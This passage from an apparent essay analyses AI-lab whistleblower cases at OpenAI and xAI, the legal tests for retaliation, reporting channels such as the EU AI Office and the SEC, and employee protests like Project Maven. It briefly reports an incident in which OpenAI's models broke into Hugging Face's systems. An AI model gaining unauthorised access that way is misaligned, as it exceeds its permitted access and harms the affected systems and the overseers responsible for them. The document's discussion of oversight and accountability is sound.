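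A third possible explanation is that OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner for being on the losing side of an internal power struggle. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* placed the dismissals after that struggle and described him as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman. According to thezvi's summary, Aschenbrenner had refused to sign the staff letter that called on the board to resign. If this was why he was dismissed, the leak would have been a pretext, but the dismissal wouldn't have been whistleblower retaliation.

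He would also have had trouble showing that the memo was a protected disclosure. Poor security is dangerous but not necessarily illegal, and California's SB 53 didn't exist yet. He doesn't appear to have brought a claim, and neither side has published the document he shared.

### The OpenAI executive who opposed "adult mode"

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed "adult mode", a plan to let adults have sexual conversations with ChatGPT. Members of OpenAI's advisory council on wellbeing also objected to the plan. Sayidali and colleagues write that the dismissal came within weeks of her objecting to a risky launch and raising concerns about child safety.

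OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that the dismissal was unrelated to anything she had raised. She denies discriminating against anyone. No court appears to have considered the matter.

OpenAI dismissed her a few weeks after she objected, which is weak evidence that the two are linked. A senior safety executive objects to things regularly, so almost any dismissal would come soon after an objection. The timing would be stronger evidence if the discrimination complaint had appeared only after she opposed the launch, or if OpenAI had known about the complaint for months and done nothing.

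Outsiders are unlikely to learn this. OpenAI has a legitimate reason to keep the male employee's complaint private, and ignoring it because the accused employee had raised safety concerns would be unfair to him. But the same privacy would protect a company that had used a weak complaint as a pretext for retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove retaliation here. That seems too pessimistic about a lawsuit, in which the accused employee could demand the investigation file, but accurate about anyone judging from news reports.

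She would also need to have made a protected disclosure. Saying that adult mode would expose children to sexual material in breach of a particular law might qualify, but saying that it was a bad product probably wouldn't.

### Devin Kim's suit against xAI and SpaceX

Of the five disputes, only Devin Kim's appears to have become a lawsuit over the dismissal itself. Kim joined Elon Musk's company xAI in 2024 as one of the first members of its post-training team, which refines a model after its initial training. He later led research tooling for xAI's chatbot, Grok. He sued in Santa Clara County Superior Court on 9 June 2026, according to a law firm's summary, *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*.

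Kim says he repeatedly warned his superiors about Grok. Daily Journal's *Former xAI engineer alleges retaliation over AI safety warnings* (2026) lists the risks as discrimination, misinformation and misuse in developing dangerous weapons. Kim was due to present his safety findings to the company's leaders in the week of 15 September 2025. According to the complaint, his supervisor, co-founder Jimmy Ba, met him before the presentation and fired him without a clear explanation.

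According to the complaint, Musk wanted proper safety testing and Ba ignored his instructions. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that the suit accuses xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, of retaliation and wrongful discharge. xAI, SpaceX and Ba, who left xAI in February 2026, did not immediately respond to requests for comment. No court appears to have ruled on the claims.

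If Kim's account is accurate, he can easily establish two parts of the test. Dismissal is an adverse act, and his employer knew about his warnings because he made them to Ba, who dismissed him. It wouldn't matter if Ba already knew about the problems, since the California Supreme Court decided in 2023 that a report can be protected even when the recipient already has the information.

The causal link looks fairly strong too. Ba allegedly dismissed Kim days before a presentation that could have shown other leaders that Ba was disregarding Musk's instructions. California protects people who might make a report, so Kim can argue that Ba dismissed him to prevent the presentation. xAI might reply that Kim had complained many times without losing his job, which would suggest that the company tolerated his complaints.

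The Star's *Former xAI staffer says he was fired for questioning Grok safety* (2026) repeats Kim's claim that Ba said "AI will kill us all anyway". This is the most quoted allegation, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because the remark might show that Ba didn't care about safety but not that he dismissed people for caring about it.

Kim's hardest task is probably to show that his warnings were protected. He needs reasonable cause to believe that he was reporting a violation of law, and his different concerns vary a lot on this point:

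- **Discrimination.** Kim says he found that Grok tended to discriminate against some racial groups, and reported this to his supervisors several times. State and federal laws forbid many kinds of racial discrimination, so this is probably his best argument. xAI could say that those laws cover how businesses treat people, and that a tendency in a chatbot's answers isn't a violation.
- **Weapons.** He feared that Grok could guide users in making bombs or biological weapons. This is a much graver danger, but in September 2025 it was hard to name a law that required xAI to prevent it. SB 53 took effect more than three months after his dismissal.
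- **European testing.** eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns, Lawsuit Claims* (2026) adds an allegation that Ba tried to avoid safety tests that the EU required for a model called Grok Code 1. This sounds like the clearest breach of a rule. But section 1102.5 refers to state, federal and local law, so a report about European law may not count.

The complaint alleges that xAI's conduct "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts". xAI could object that this is a prediction, while the statute protects information about violations. Kim's lawyers also say he believed the company's disregard for safety was unlawful. The court will consider whether that belief was reasonable, and his original reports will probably matter more than how his lawyers describe them now. It would help him considerably more if he had reported that something might break civil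 rights law than if he had reported only that it was unsafe.

His lawyers call his concerns "remarkably prescient" because Grok users later made sexualised images of real people on a large scale. This may impress a jury, but it has limited legal value, because employees don't have to be right to be protected, and news reports of the suit describe different concerns.

If Kim proves his part of the case, xAI will have to show clearly that it would have dismissed him anyway. Its case will be stronger if it has records of poor performance from before his warnings, or if someone other than Ba decided to close his team. Kim's promotion to a leadership position within months of joining makes a claim of poor performance somewhat less likely to succeed. xAI also weakened its case by not explaining the dismissal at the time, although an at-will employer doesn't have to give a reason.

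eWeek presents the issue as whether Kim's warnings were protected concerns or workplace friction. They could easily have been both. Someone who keeps telling his boss that a product is unsafe will cause friction, and if the warnings themselves caused it, the company can't treat the friction as an independent reason for dismissing him.

The wrongful discharge claim is probably harder to win, because California courts generally require the improper reason to be a substantial reason for the discharge, not just a contributing factor. SpaceX may also argue that it is the wrong defendant, since it merged with xAI only after Kim left.

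### The three OpenAI safety employees

On 1 October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the evaluation group that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident independently. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) noted that all three had regularly posted about AI safety in the preceding weeks.

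OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that three researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The three responded on 8 October with an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees and advisers. The next day the company accused them of a "significant breach of trust" and said its decision to part ways with them was not about their raising safety concerns, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

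OpenAI hasn't published its specific reasons. Forlini reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) that the company described a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but didn't connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. Korbak said OpenAI had told him verbally, not in writing, that it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.

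The letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* defends each of them separately. Korbak says OpenAI was still writing its policies for the investigation while the work was under way, and that he tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni was seeking commitments from several companies to keep their models' written reasoning readable, so that people could check it for signs of misbehaviour. He says he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

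Wang's case concerns her access to an executive's email. She says she had permission to use the account for recruiting, and that she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but it didn't. The executive's messages appeared in the same inbox as her own. She says she opened a sensitive one by accident and told the executive within minutes.

The three also deny giving The Information the material for a September article about whether people could still monitor OpenAI's Astra model. They mention a rumour about a leaked board-level memo, which they say OpenAI never raised with them.

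Some of these statements are compatible. OpenAI may honestly believe that it didn't dismiss Korbak for raising safety concerns, and Korbak that it dismissed him for doing safety work. They could also agree on exactly what he sent to METR and still disagree about whether he was allowed to send it.

The law may offer the three limited help. California protects reports to officials, managers and certain colleagues, but METR is a private organisation, so if OpenAI dismissed Korbak only because of what he told METR, the dismissal might be unfair but lawful. A claim would be stronger if he or the others had warned managers or directors about a legal violation or a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it, and OpenAI had then used the contacts with outsiders as an excuse. The three say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety, which OpenAI disputes (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees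 question the company's commitment to safety*). None of them appears to have sued, and OpenAI hasn't announced any change to its decision.

### Telling a pretext from a real cause

Accusations of leaking are especially hard to check because the evidence may be confidential. OpenAI can't easily prove that Balesni shared a secret without revealing it, and he can't publish the document to prove that it was harmless. Safety staff also handle sensitive information every day and often talk to outside experts, so over a year many of them will probably break some rule about confidentiality. A company that wanted to dismiss one of them could search her messages until it found a real violation.

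Both sides also have reasons to distort the truth. A company that has retaliated will deny it, and an employee who has leaked secrets would rather be known as a whistleblower. The following evidence would help tell these cases apart.

| Evidence | Points towards a pretext | Points towards a real cause |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the investigation | Soon after the report, with no particular suspicion | Before managers knew about the report |
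| The rule | Unwritten, new or vague | Written, familiar to staff and already in force |
| Treatment of colleagues | Others did the same and kept their jobs | The company also dismissed people who had raised no concerns |
| The stated reason | It changes, or the employee never gets one | It matches records from before the dispute |
| The decision-maker | Someone the report criticised | Someone who didn't know about the report |

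None of these is conclusive. An investigation might start just after a report because the report revealed that the employee had taken documents. But if several pointed the same way, a reasonable person could reach a view.

The most informative evidence is probably how the company treated colleagues who did the same thing. If ten people at OpenAI shared similar drafts with outside researchers and the company dismissed only the one who had criticised its security, the rule against sharing them can't fully explain the dismissal. If it dismissed all ten, the criticism probably made no difference.

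Wang's account should be the easiest to check, because a request to IT and a message to an executive would both be dated. Email logs might also show how many messages she opened. If the records match her account, dismissing her looks very harsh for an accident she reported herself, and people would reasonably look for another explanation. Korbak's case depends more on judgement, because someone would have to decide what an unfinished policy allowed.

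Nearly all of this evidence belongs to the company. A lawsuit can force the company to hand it over, which is one reason Kim's case could reveal more than the other four. An employee who tries to collect the evidence herself takes a serious risk. After Gebru's departure, her co-lead Margaret Mitchell reportedly used a script to search her own messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021 and accused her of moving confidential documents and other employees' private data outside the company.

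### What colleagues learn from an open case

A suspicion of retaliation can be enough to keep a colleague quiet, even without the proof a court would need. If the tester thinks there is a one-in-three chance that OpenAI dismissed the three employees for their safety work, she has a good reason to avoid similar work, even though she thinks the company is probably telling the truth.

An employee can't expect a quick answer either. UBS dismissed Murray in 2012, and a jury found in his favour in 2017. An appeals court threw out the verdict, the Supreme Court ruled for him in 2024, and the appeals court threw out the verdict again in 2025 because of the wording of one jury instruction. Many other cases end in private settlements, where the employee may receive compensation but her colleagues learn nothing.

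The uncertainty can also affect people who never intended to blow the whistle. Korbak and colleagues write that if conduct that was normal last month is now grounds for dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". An employee who is unsure what is allowed will probably be overly cautious, for instance by sending METR less information or asking a lawyer to approve each message. In the letter, they also say they fear that OpenAI will use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access, although Altman publicly promised auditors employee-like access in September.

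There is little evidence that OpenAI's remaining employees are now afraid to speak, and most of it comes from the three dismissed employees, who have an interest in saying so. Nobody appears to have surveyed staff before and after the dismissals. Some employees may even feel reassured, since people share sensitive findings more freely when they trust their colleagues not to pass them on.

OpenAI could reduce the fear without revealing secrets. It could give dismissed employees a written reason, which Korbak says he didn't receive. It could also publish rules on what staff may share with outside evaluators, as the letter requests. An independent reviewer could compare the three cases with how the company treated similar conduct by others, and tell staff whether the treatment was consistent. OpenAI already promises not to retaliate against people who raise concerns in good faith, but employees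 can't tell from the promise alone whether the company kept it in these cases.

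## Where employees can turn outside the company

If the tester decides that nobody inside the company will act in time, she can take her finding to an official, a legislator, a lawyer or a support organisation. A lawyer can advise her this week but can't order the company to do anything. A regulator may be able to fine the company, though that could take years.

### Public officials

For most frontier AI employees, the obvious official to report to is the California Attorney General, who alone can sue for SB 53's civil penalties. California *Labor Code section 1102.7* also requires the Attorney General to run a general whistleblower hotline. Staff must refer each call to the appropriate authority and keep the caller's identity confidential during the initial review.

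SB 53 allows the California Attorney General to pass a covered employee's report to legislators, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering any risk to trade secrets and security. The public can't obtain the report through a records request. From 2027, the Attorney General must send legislators an anonymised summary each year, which may give the first indication of whether anyone uses this route.

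The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* warns that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if the company hasn't broken a law, and that the office needs access to specialist expertise. An official could therefore find the tester's report alarming but have no power to delay the launch. SB 53 also protects reports to a federal authority, but according to the institute, no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks.

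California's Office of Emergency Services runs a separate portal, which its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes as open to the public and companies. The portal takes reports of critical safety incidents, most of which involve harm that has already happened, and the tester has no incident to report yet. Officials must review reports from companies but can choose whether to review those from the public.

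The SEC can act if a company has misled investors. It accepts anonymous tips through a lawyer and can pay people whose information leads to a large penalty. According to the *OWB 2021 Annual Report* (2022) from the SEC's Office of the Whistleblower, investigators are more likely to see tips that are specific, timely and backed by documents. A tip that reads only "the safeguards are weak" would probably not reach them. A tester would do better to write "the company told investors in March that the model refuses hacking requests, and a February test found that it often doesn't".

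Legislators can question executives in public and change the law, but they can't fine a company or stop a launch. Writing to them may also leave an employee without legal protection. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* says it is unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a "federal authority" under SB 53. California's general whistleblower law protects people who give evidence of a violation to a public body holding an inquiry. An employee may therefore be safer answering a committee's questions than sending the same information to a senator unprompted.

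### Lawyers and support organisations

AIWI recommends seeing an independent lawyer first. The lawyer can work out which laws cover the report, help the employee document it without breaking the law and prepare her for retaliation. The employee may also be able to show the lawyer trade secrets under the federal immunity.

AIWI refers people to specialised non-profits and pro bono lawyers through its Contact Hub. It also offers financial support through a grant programme, Defense Grants For AI Whistleblowers. Free advice and grants matter most to junior staff and contractors, who are less likely to have savings to live on during a dispute.

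AIWI's Third Opinion service is for insiders who aren't sure whether they have found a real problem. An insider and AIWI choose independent experts together, and she can then question them anonymously over a secure platform without revealing confidential information. The tester couldn't mention her result, but she could ask what failure rate would worry someone who defends hospital networks, and whether account monitoring usually catches such attackers. If the answers reassured her, that might prevent an unnecessary investigation.

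Psst, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers in the tech industry, offers an encrypted online safe where employees can leave information. Its lawyers look for connections between what different people have left. This could help when several employees each know part of a story, or when no one wants to be the only source.

None of these organisations can make a company do anything. Telling them confidential details may also be riskier than telling an official, since American whistleblower laws generally don't protect disclosures to private groups.

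### One report from first contact to possible action

A tester working in Dublin under an Irish contract could turn to the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models and opened a reporting tool in late November 2025. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and board members among those who can use it.

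The tester calls a lawyer on her own phone, outside work. He confirms that EU law now protects her report. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* quotes the Commission's warning that this protection did not yet apply when its whistleblower tool opened.

They then decide what evidence to include. She might give the date of the test and the title of the internal report, so that the AI Office can ask the company for the report. Copying the test results herself could give the company a reason to dismiss her. She also writes down what she doesn't know, such as how well the account monitoring works.

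The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts anonymous reports and supporting documents in any EU language. An employee can then use a secure inbox to follow her report's progress and answer questions without giving her name. An official might ask how many requests she tested and who accepted the result. She has to keep checking the inbox, because the AI Office may have no other way to reach her.

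An employee has to choose the right form, because the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* is a separate channel that requires complainants to identify themselves.

If officials think the report is credible, they can demand documents from the company and test the model themselves. The wording of their request could help the company identify the employee who made the report. If they ask about "the test with a one-in-five failure rate", the company will know that one of five people talked. It will learn much less if they ask for every cybersecurity test of the model, and she can suggest this broader request in her report.

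The AI Office might then find that account monitoring reduces the risk enough and close the matter. It might instead require changes or eventually fine the company. But the Commission doesn't promise a decision before a launch, and two weeks is very little time for officials to obtain and assess documents.

A tester in San Francisco could apparently use the same tool, since it is open to anyone with a professional connection to a provider. But EU employment protection depends on her contract, so she would rely mostly on anonymity.

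### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

Little research follows whistleblowers from their first report to their last. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) tries to fill part of this gap by studying 30 people drawn at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American non-profit. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. For each one, Beri and Baker spent roughly 90 to 180 minutes reading interviews, news reports and academic sources, and filled in 58 fields of data. They give many results as ranges because some facts were unavailable.

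At least 90% of the whistleblowers were insiders, and about 80% of those were mid-level employees or executives. Their average age was 45. At least two-thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the problem. Half of the first reports went to someone outside the organisation, compared with at least 83% of the last reports.

At least 87% of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied appeared to have a moral motive. Many had other motives too. At least a third held a grudge, and 27% had something to gain financially. Whistleblowers and reporters both have reasons to make motives sound noble, so Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each case and considered who would have gained from speaking up. They also cite a study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers, whose main motives were integrity, justice and altruism even though they could earn large rewards.

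Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, most often harassment (27–37%) or unjust dismissal (20–30%). At least four received death threats. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43–57% but helped those of 17–30%. Only four (13%) sought anonymity. All four got it at first, but two later lost it.

Of the people who eventually reported, 43–83% had first feared retaliation, and 40–83% had doubted that anyone would act. Many of them had the same concerns that keep others silent, though the ranges are too wide to show which concern is more common.

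The sample is seriously biased, as Beri and Baker acknowledge, because it contains only famous people whose reports succeeded. Someone who reported a problem anonymously and saw it fixed is unlikely to be on either list, so 13% is almost certainly too low for whistleblowers in general. Retaliation could be overrepresented, because a dismissal or a death threat makes a case more newsworthy. Moral motives may be too, since people who compile lists of notable whistleblowers probably prefer those they admire.

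The sample is also so small that, even if it were unbiased, the true retaliation rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. Because everyone in it spoke up, the study can't show how these people differ from colleagues who stayed silent, though Beri and Baker looked for information about them. Its strongest evidence is probably about the sequence of events. A separate study of British whistleblowers also found that people turn to more independent recipients with each attempt.

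### A whistleblower office for AI

Beri and Baker argue for an office that would receive, investigate and reward tips about the whole AI industry. Tips might reveal breaches of domestic AI law, chip smuggling, or violations of a future international agreement. In the United States, employees could also use the office to report AI risks to a federal body that has a mandate to handle them.

Under the proposal, the office would accept anonymous tips, through a lawyer or an online platform, and protect whistleblowers' identities with strong cybersecurity. The law would ban retaliation, and ideally officials would look for it instead of waiting for complaints. People facing threats of violence would be eligible for witness protection. A separate proposal would offer visas to informants abroad.

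The office would also need enough staff to handle tips. Critics of the SEC's programme say that 30 to 50 employees handle tens of thousands of tips a year. Beri and Baker recommend attracting good tips through press releases, mandatory training for AI staff, public endorsements and an advice service for people who can't tell whether they have found a violation. The advice service would probably be most useful to the tester, whose legal position is unclear despite a clear test result.

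### Paying whistleblowers

Beri and Baker's most controversial recommendation is to pay whistleblowers a share of any penalties that result from their tips. The SEC already pays them 10–30%. In fiscal year 2021 it awarded about $564 million to 108 people, and the five largest awards made up around 60% of the total. It paid the maximum share in 85% of final award orders that year. The awards come from penalties and don't reduce what harmed investors receive.

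Beri and Baker would pay AI employees a higher share unless the penalties were very large, because these employees may give up exceptionally well-paid careers. They cite a review of experiments that found rewards make people more likely to report. Financial motives were fairly uncommon in their own sample, but this is weak evidence about whether rewards work, since only four of the 30 people used a legal process that could have paid them.

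Rewards could encourage false or worthless tips. In fiscal year 2024 the SEC received about 24,980 tips and gave awards to only 47 people. Beri and Baker reply that the number of bad tips matters less than how likely a bad tip is to lead to a penalty. If innocent companies were often punished, firms would have less reason to obey the law. This is a good answer as long as the office has enough staff to check the tips it receives. The SEC has also permanently barred two people who filed hundreds of frivolous award claims.

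Another objection is that money could displace moral motives. People who would have spoken up out of duty might come to see reporting as a transaction, or worry that others will. Beri and Baker describe the experimental evidence on this as conflicting but think the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos (2019), in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, examined lawsuits under the False Claims Act, which rewards people who expose fraud against the US government. Only half of the whistleblowers had reported internally before they contacted the regulator, and only 30% of the cases settled. Whistleblowers were less likely to report internally at companies with weaker governance, and those companies were also less likely to investigate internally and more likely to retaliate. So although both numbers could suggest that rewards tempt people to skip internal channels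 and make weak claims, many of the people who went straight to the government may have judged their employers correctly.

Rewards could also tempt people to wait, because a larger violation can bring a larger penalty. The SEC can reduce an award for unreasonable delay, and in fiscal year 2021 it found delays ranging from two years to more than five in seven matters. In AI safety, delay could be much more harmful than in most securities cases, because a warning is most useful before release. An AI office might therefore need to pay for early warnings even when there is no penalty to share.

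Without such a change, rewards would do little for the tester. If her company has broken no law, there is no penalty and so no reward. Even if it had broken SB 53, the maximum penalty is $1 million, so a 10–30% share would give her at most $100,000 to $300,000 per violation. That is a poor incentive to risk $2 million in equity. Beri and Baker recognise the general problem and say that penalties must outweigh what a company gains from breaking the law.

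Beri and Baker add that a reward should never exceed the penalty, or an employee and a company could arrange a violation and split the profit. They also suggest that a gradual start may be wiser, because AI companies may use an overly generous first scheme as an argument against other rules, such as mandatory audits.

### Whether to report internally first

OpenAI prefers employees to raise safety concerns in ordinary work discussions, and Anthropic offers informal outreach before a formal report. The best argument for raising concerns internally is speed, since engineers at the tester's company could improve the safeguards in a few days, while an official would first have to learn what the model is. She also need not lose a reward by reporting internally, since the SEC may increase an award for someone who did so.

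The National Whistleblower Center gives nearly the opposite advice. According to AIWI, it tells insiders to generally avoid internal channels, not just company legal departments. An internal report alerts the people who may want to punish the employee, but they may never learn of an anonymous report to a regulator.

AIWI cites two figures in support: 75% of successful SEC whistleblowers, and 95% of people in retaliation cases documented by the SEC, had first reported internally. These figures don't show whether starting internally raises the risk of retaliation, because neither measures the share of all reporters who start that way. Suppose 1,000 employees report problems and 100 suffer retaliation, including 95 who started internally. If 750 of the 1,000 had started internally, the retaliation rate would be 12.7% for them and 2% for everyone else, so an internal report would seem about six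 times as risky. If 950 had started internally, the rate would be 10% in both groups.

The 75% figure comes from the SEC's report for fiscal year 2021 and covers only insiders, who made up about 60% of that year's award recipients. "More than 75%" of those insiders, or roughly 45% of all recipients, had either raised their concerns internally or understood that a supervisor or compliance officer already knew. AIWI's campaign page describes the figure as three-quarters of award recipients, without limiting it to insiders. The figure may also vary from year to year. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb noted in *Record-Breaking Year for Whistleblowers Suggests Disconnect in Internal Reporting* (2022) that a larger share of successful insiders than before had skipped internal reporting.

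The 95% figure matches a result in *Empirical Data Supports Efforts to Reform Internal Corporate Whistleblower Protections* and doesn't appear to come from the SEC. For that paper, Kohn, Petit and colleagues read published decisions from 2010 to 2018 in retaliation cases under the Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank acts. In the 102 cases where it was clear how the employee had reported, 91% had reported only internally, 5% only to the government and 4% both ways. Nineteen employees had won a ruling that the retaliation was illegal, and 18 of them (95%) had reported only internally. If one of the 19 had reported differently, that percentage would have changed by about five points.

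| Group | How they reported |
|---|---|
| Insiders who won SEC awards, 2021 | More than 75% internally first, or knew that the company knew; all went to the SEC |
| Published retaliation decisions, 2010–2018 (Kohn and colleagues) | 91% only internally |
| Retaliation cases that employees won (Kohn and colleagues) | 95% only internally |
| False Claims Act lawsuits (Heese and colleagues) | 50% internally first; all went to the regulator |
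| Famous whistleblowers (Beri and Baker) | 50% internally first |

The word "internal" means different things in AIWI's two figures. Everyone in the SEC's group eventually went to the SEC, but almost no one in Kohn and colleagues' group went to the government. An employee who told her manager and then the SEC would count towards the 75%, but in the retaliation study she would be among the 4% who reported both ways. Dividing one figure by the other therefore doesn't give a meaningful estimate of risk.

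Both groups also leave out most people who report problems. If a manager listens and fixes the problem, the employee has no reason to go to the SEC or to court. The share of all reporters who start internally is therefore probably well above 75%, which would make internal reporting look less dangerous than AIWI's figures imply. But many victims of retaliation settle privately or never sue, and nobody knows which route they used.

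The advice and the statistics aren't independent. Stephen Kohn, the study's lead author, chairs the National Whistleblower Center's board and is a founding partner of a law firm that represents whistleblowers. He may well be right, and working with his clients has given him experience few researchers have. But he has seen many cases where internal reporting went badly and presumably few where it went well.

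A better study would follow everyone who raised a concern at a set of companies, including those whose managers fixed the problem. Until someone does one, an employee can learn more from her own company's record than from a general percentage. AIWI suggests asking whether senior managers are likely to be unaware of the problem, how the company treated the last people who spoke up, and how independent the people who receive reports are.

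The tester's manager already knows about her finding, so she has lost some of the protection of secrecy. Reporting it above him within the company adds some risk, but it is the route most likely to change anything within two weeks. If her lawyer thinks the law covers both reports, she could go to Compliance and a regulator on the same day.

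## Petitions, open letters and public resignations

If neither Compliance nor a regulator acts before the launch, the tester can ask colleagues to object with her, or she can resign and say why. AI staff have done both many times since 2018. Their effect is hard to judge because a company that changes its plans after a protest may have had other reasons.

### How collective dissent works

Employees have leverage when a company can't easily replace them. If one tester refuses to work on a launch, her manager can give her tasks to someone else, but if all thirty engineers who know how to run the model refuse, the launch will probably slip. Employees can refuse together even at companies with no recognised union, such as OpenAI.

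Employees are also safer when many of them sign, because a company can dismiss one signatory much more easily than 3,000. But the first people to sign can't know how many will follow. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this problem in 1978 with a model in which each person joins a protest once a certain number of others have. Suppose that among 100 employees, one will sign alone, one will sign after one other person has, one after two others, and so on up to 99. All 100 end up signing. If the second person needs two earlier signatures instead of one, the petition stops at a single name, even though opinions in the group have barely changed. A short list of names is therefore weak evidence that few people agree. Organisers can reduce the problem by collecting names privately and publishing them only when they have enough.

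Going public with a concern draws the attention of customers, legislators, investors and potential recruits, whom executives may find harder to ignore than their own staff. It also adds legal risk for employees. US labour law protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions, but it excludes supervisors and often doesn't cover protests about a company's products or customers.

### Project Maven

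Google's Project Maven contract is the best-known case in which AI staff changed a company's decision. Under the contract, Google helped the US Defense Department use machine learning to analyse drone footage. Most employees learned about it in early 2018. About 4,000 of them, roughly 5% of the workforce, signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and adopt a policy that Google would never build "warfare technology". About a dozen people resigned.

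Google first answered that its software only flagged images for people to review and was for non-offensive uses. On 1 June 2018, Diane Greene, who ran its cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. A week later, Google published AI principles that ruled out weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, as well as surveillance that violated international norms.

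The case for crediting the staff is strong. According to Gizmodo, Greene told employees that the backlash had been terrible for the company, and no other obvious reason for Google to give up the work has emerged. But the contract was initially small, so Google had little to lose at first. Greene had told staff it was worth $9 million, although leaked emails indicated that executives hoped it would grow into much more.

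The employees got less than they had asked for. Google completed the existing contract, and Pichai said it would continue to work with the military in other areas. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors. The principles affected at least one later decision. In October 2018, Google cited them as one reason for not bidding on a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. The other reason was that it lacked some of the required government certifications.

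In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles the list of applications it would not pursue, which included weapons. James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, two of its senior executives, wrote that democracies should lead in AI development and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together to support national security. In the new principles Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but no longer rules out weapons. The pledge had lasted less than seven years. The employees who won it had no contract or law to enforce it, and many had presumably left by then.

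### Google's dismissals over Project Nimbus

Project Nimbus is a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud services to the Israeli government. Employees had objected to it since 2021. On 16 April 2024, protesters who wanted Google to drop the contract held sit-ins at its offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California. In Sunnyvale, they occupied the office of the head of Google's cloud business. Police arrested nine people.

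Google dismissed 28 employees the next day and about 50 in total. It said that each had taken part in disruptive activity inside its buildings, but the organisers said that some had only watched or talked to the protesters. Pichai told staff that the company was not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics". Google kept the Nimbus contract, which it said was not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military work.

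Tactics could partly explain the difference from Maven, since occupying an executive's office is easier to punish than signing a letter. In May 2024, however, about 200 people at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts. They were again roughly 5% of staff, and Time magazine reported three months later that they had received no meaningful response.

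Google's changed circumstances seem at least as important as the tactics. Nimbus was worth far more than the original Maven contract, and by 2024 Google was competing hard for government cloud customers. It had also cut 12,000 jobs the year before, which made employees' threats to leave less worrying.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft employees protested for more than a year against the Israeli military's use of the company's cloud service, Azure. They wanted Microsoft to end all its contracts with the military. The company dismissed several people who had interrupted its events and had occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith, in August 2025.

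In May 2025 Microsoft said that internal and external reviews had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but acknowledged that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers. In August the Guardian and two partner publications reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud on a huge scale. Their reporting drew partly on leaked Microsoft documents. Microsoft ordered another review, and on 25 September it announced that it had found evidence supporting parts of the report. The company cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry but kept its other contracts with the country.

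Smith thanked the Guardian and said its reporting had given Microsoft information the company could not get itself, because it doesn't look at customers' data. The sequence of events supports him, since months of protest had led to a review that found nothing, while a specific allegation that Microsoft could check led to a decision within seven weeks. The protests may still have mattered, because they made the subject harder to drop and may have encouraged insiders to talk to journalists.

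That November, Microsoft added an option to its internal reporting system for concerns about how the company develops and deploys its technology. Employees with similar concerns can now report them formally, but Microsoft still decides what to do about them.

### Letters about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its bans on military use of its AI model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused. By 27 February, more than 300 Google employees and more than 60 at OpenAI had signed an open letter asking their own executives to hold to the same limits. The signatories argued that the Pentagon was trying to make each company fear that the others would give in, and that this would work only if nobody knew where the others stood.

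The letter was unusual because its signatories supported a competitor's management. A company that refuses a contract on principle may lose it to a rival, as Google's withdrawal from Maven showed. If staff at all the likely suppliers object, the customer has fewer alternatives.

The Pentagon ended its work with Anthropic and designated the company a supply-chain risk. Hours after Anthropic's deadline expired, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply models for classified work. Sam Altman said the agreement prohibited mass domestic surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. After several days of criticism, OpenAI added more explicit wording against surveillance of Americans, and Altman admitted that the original announcement had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

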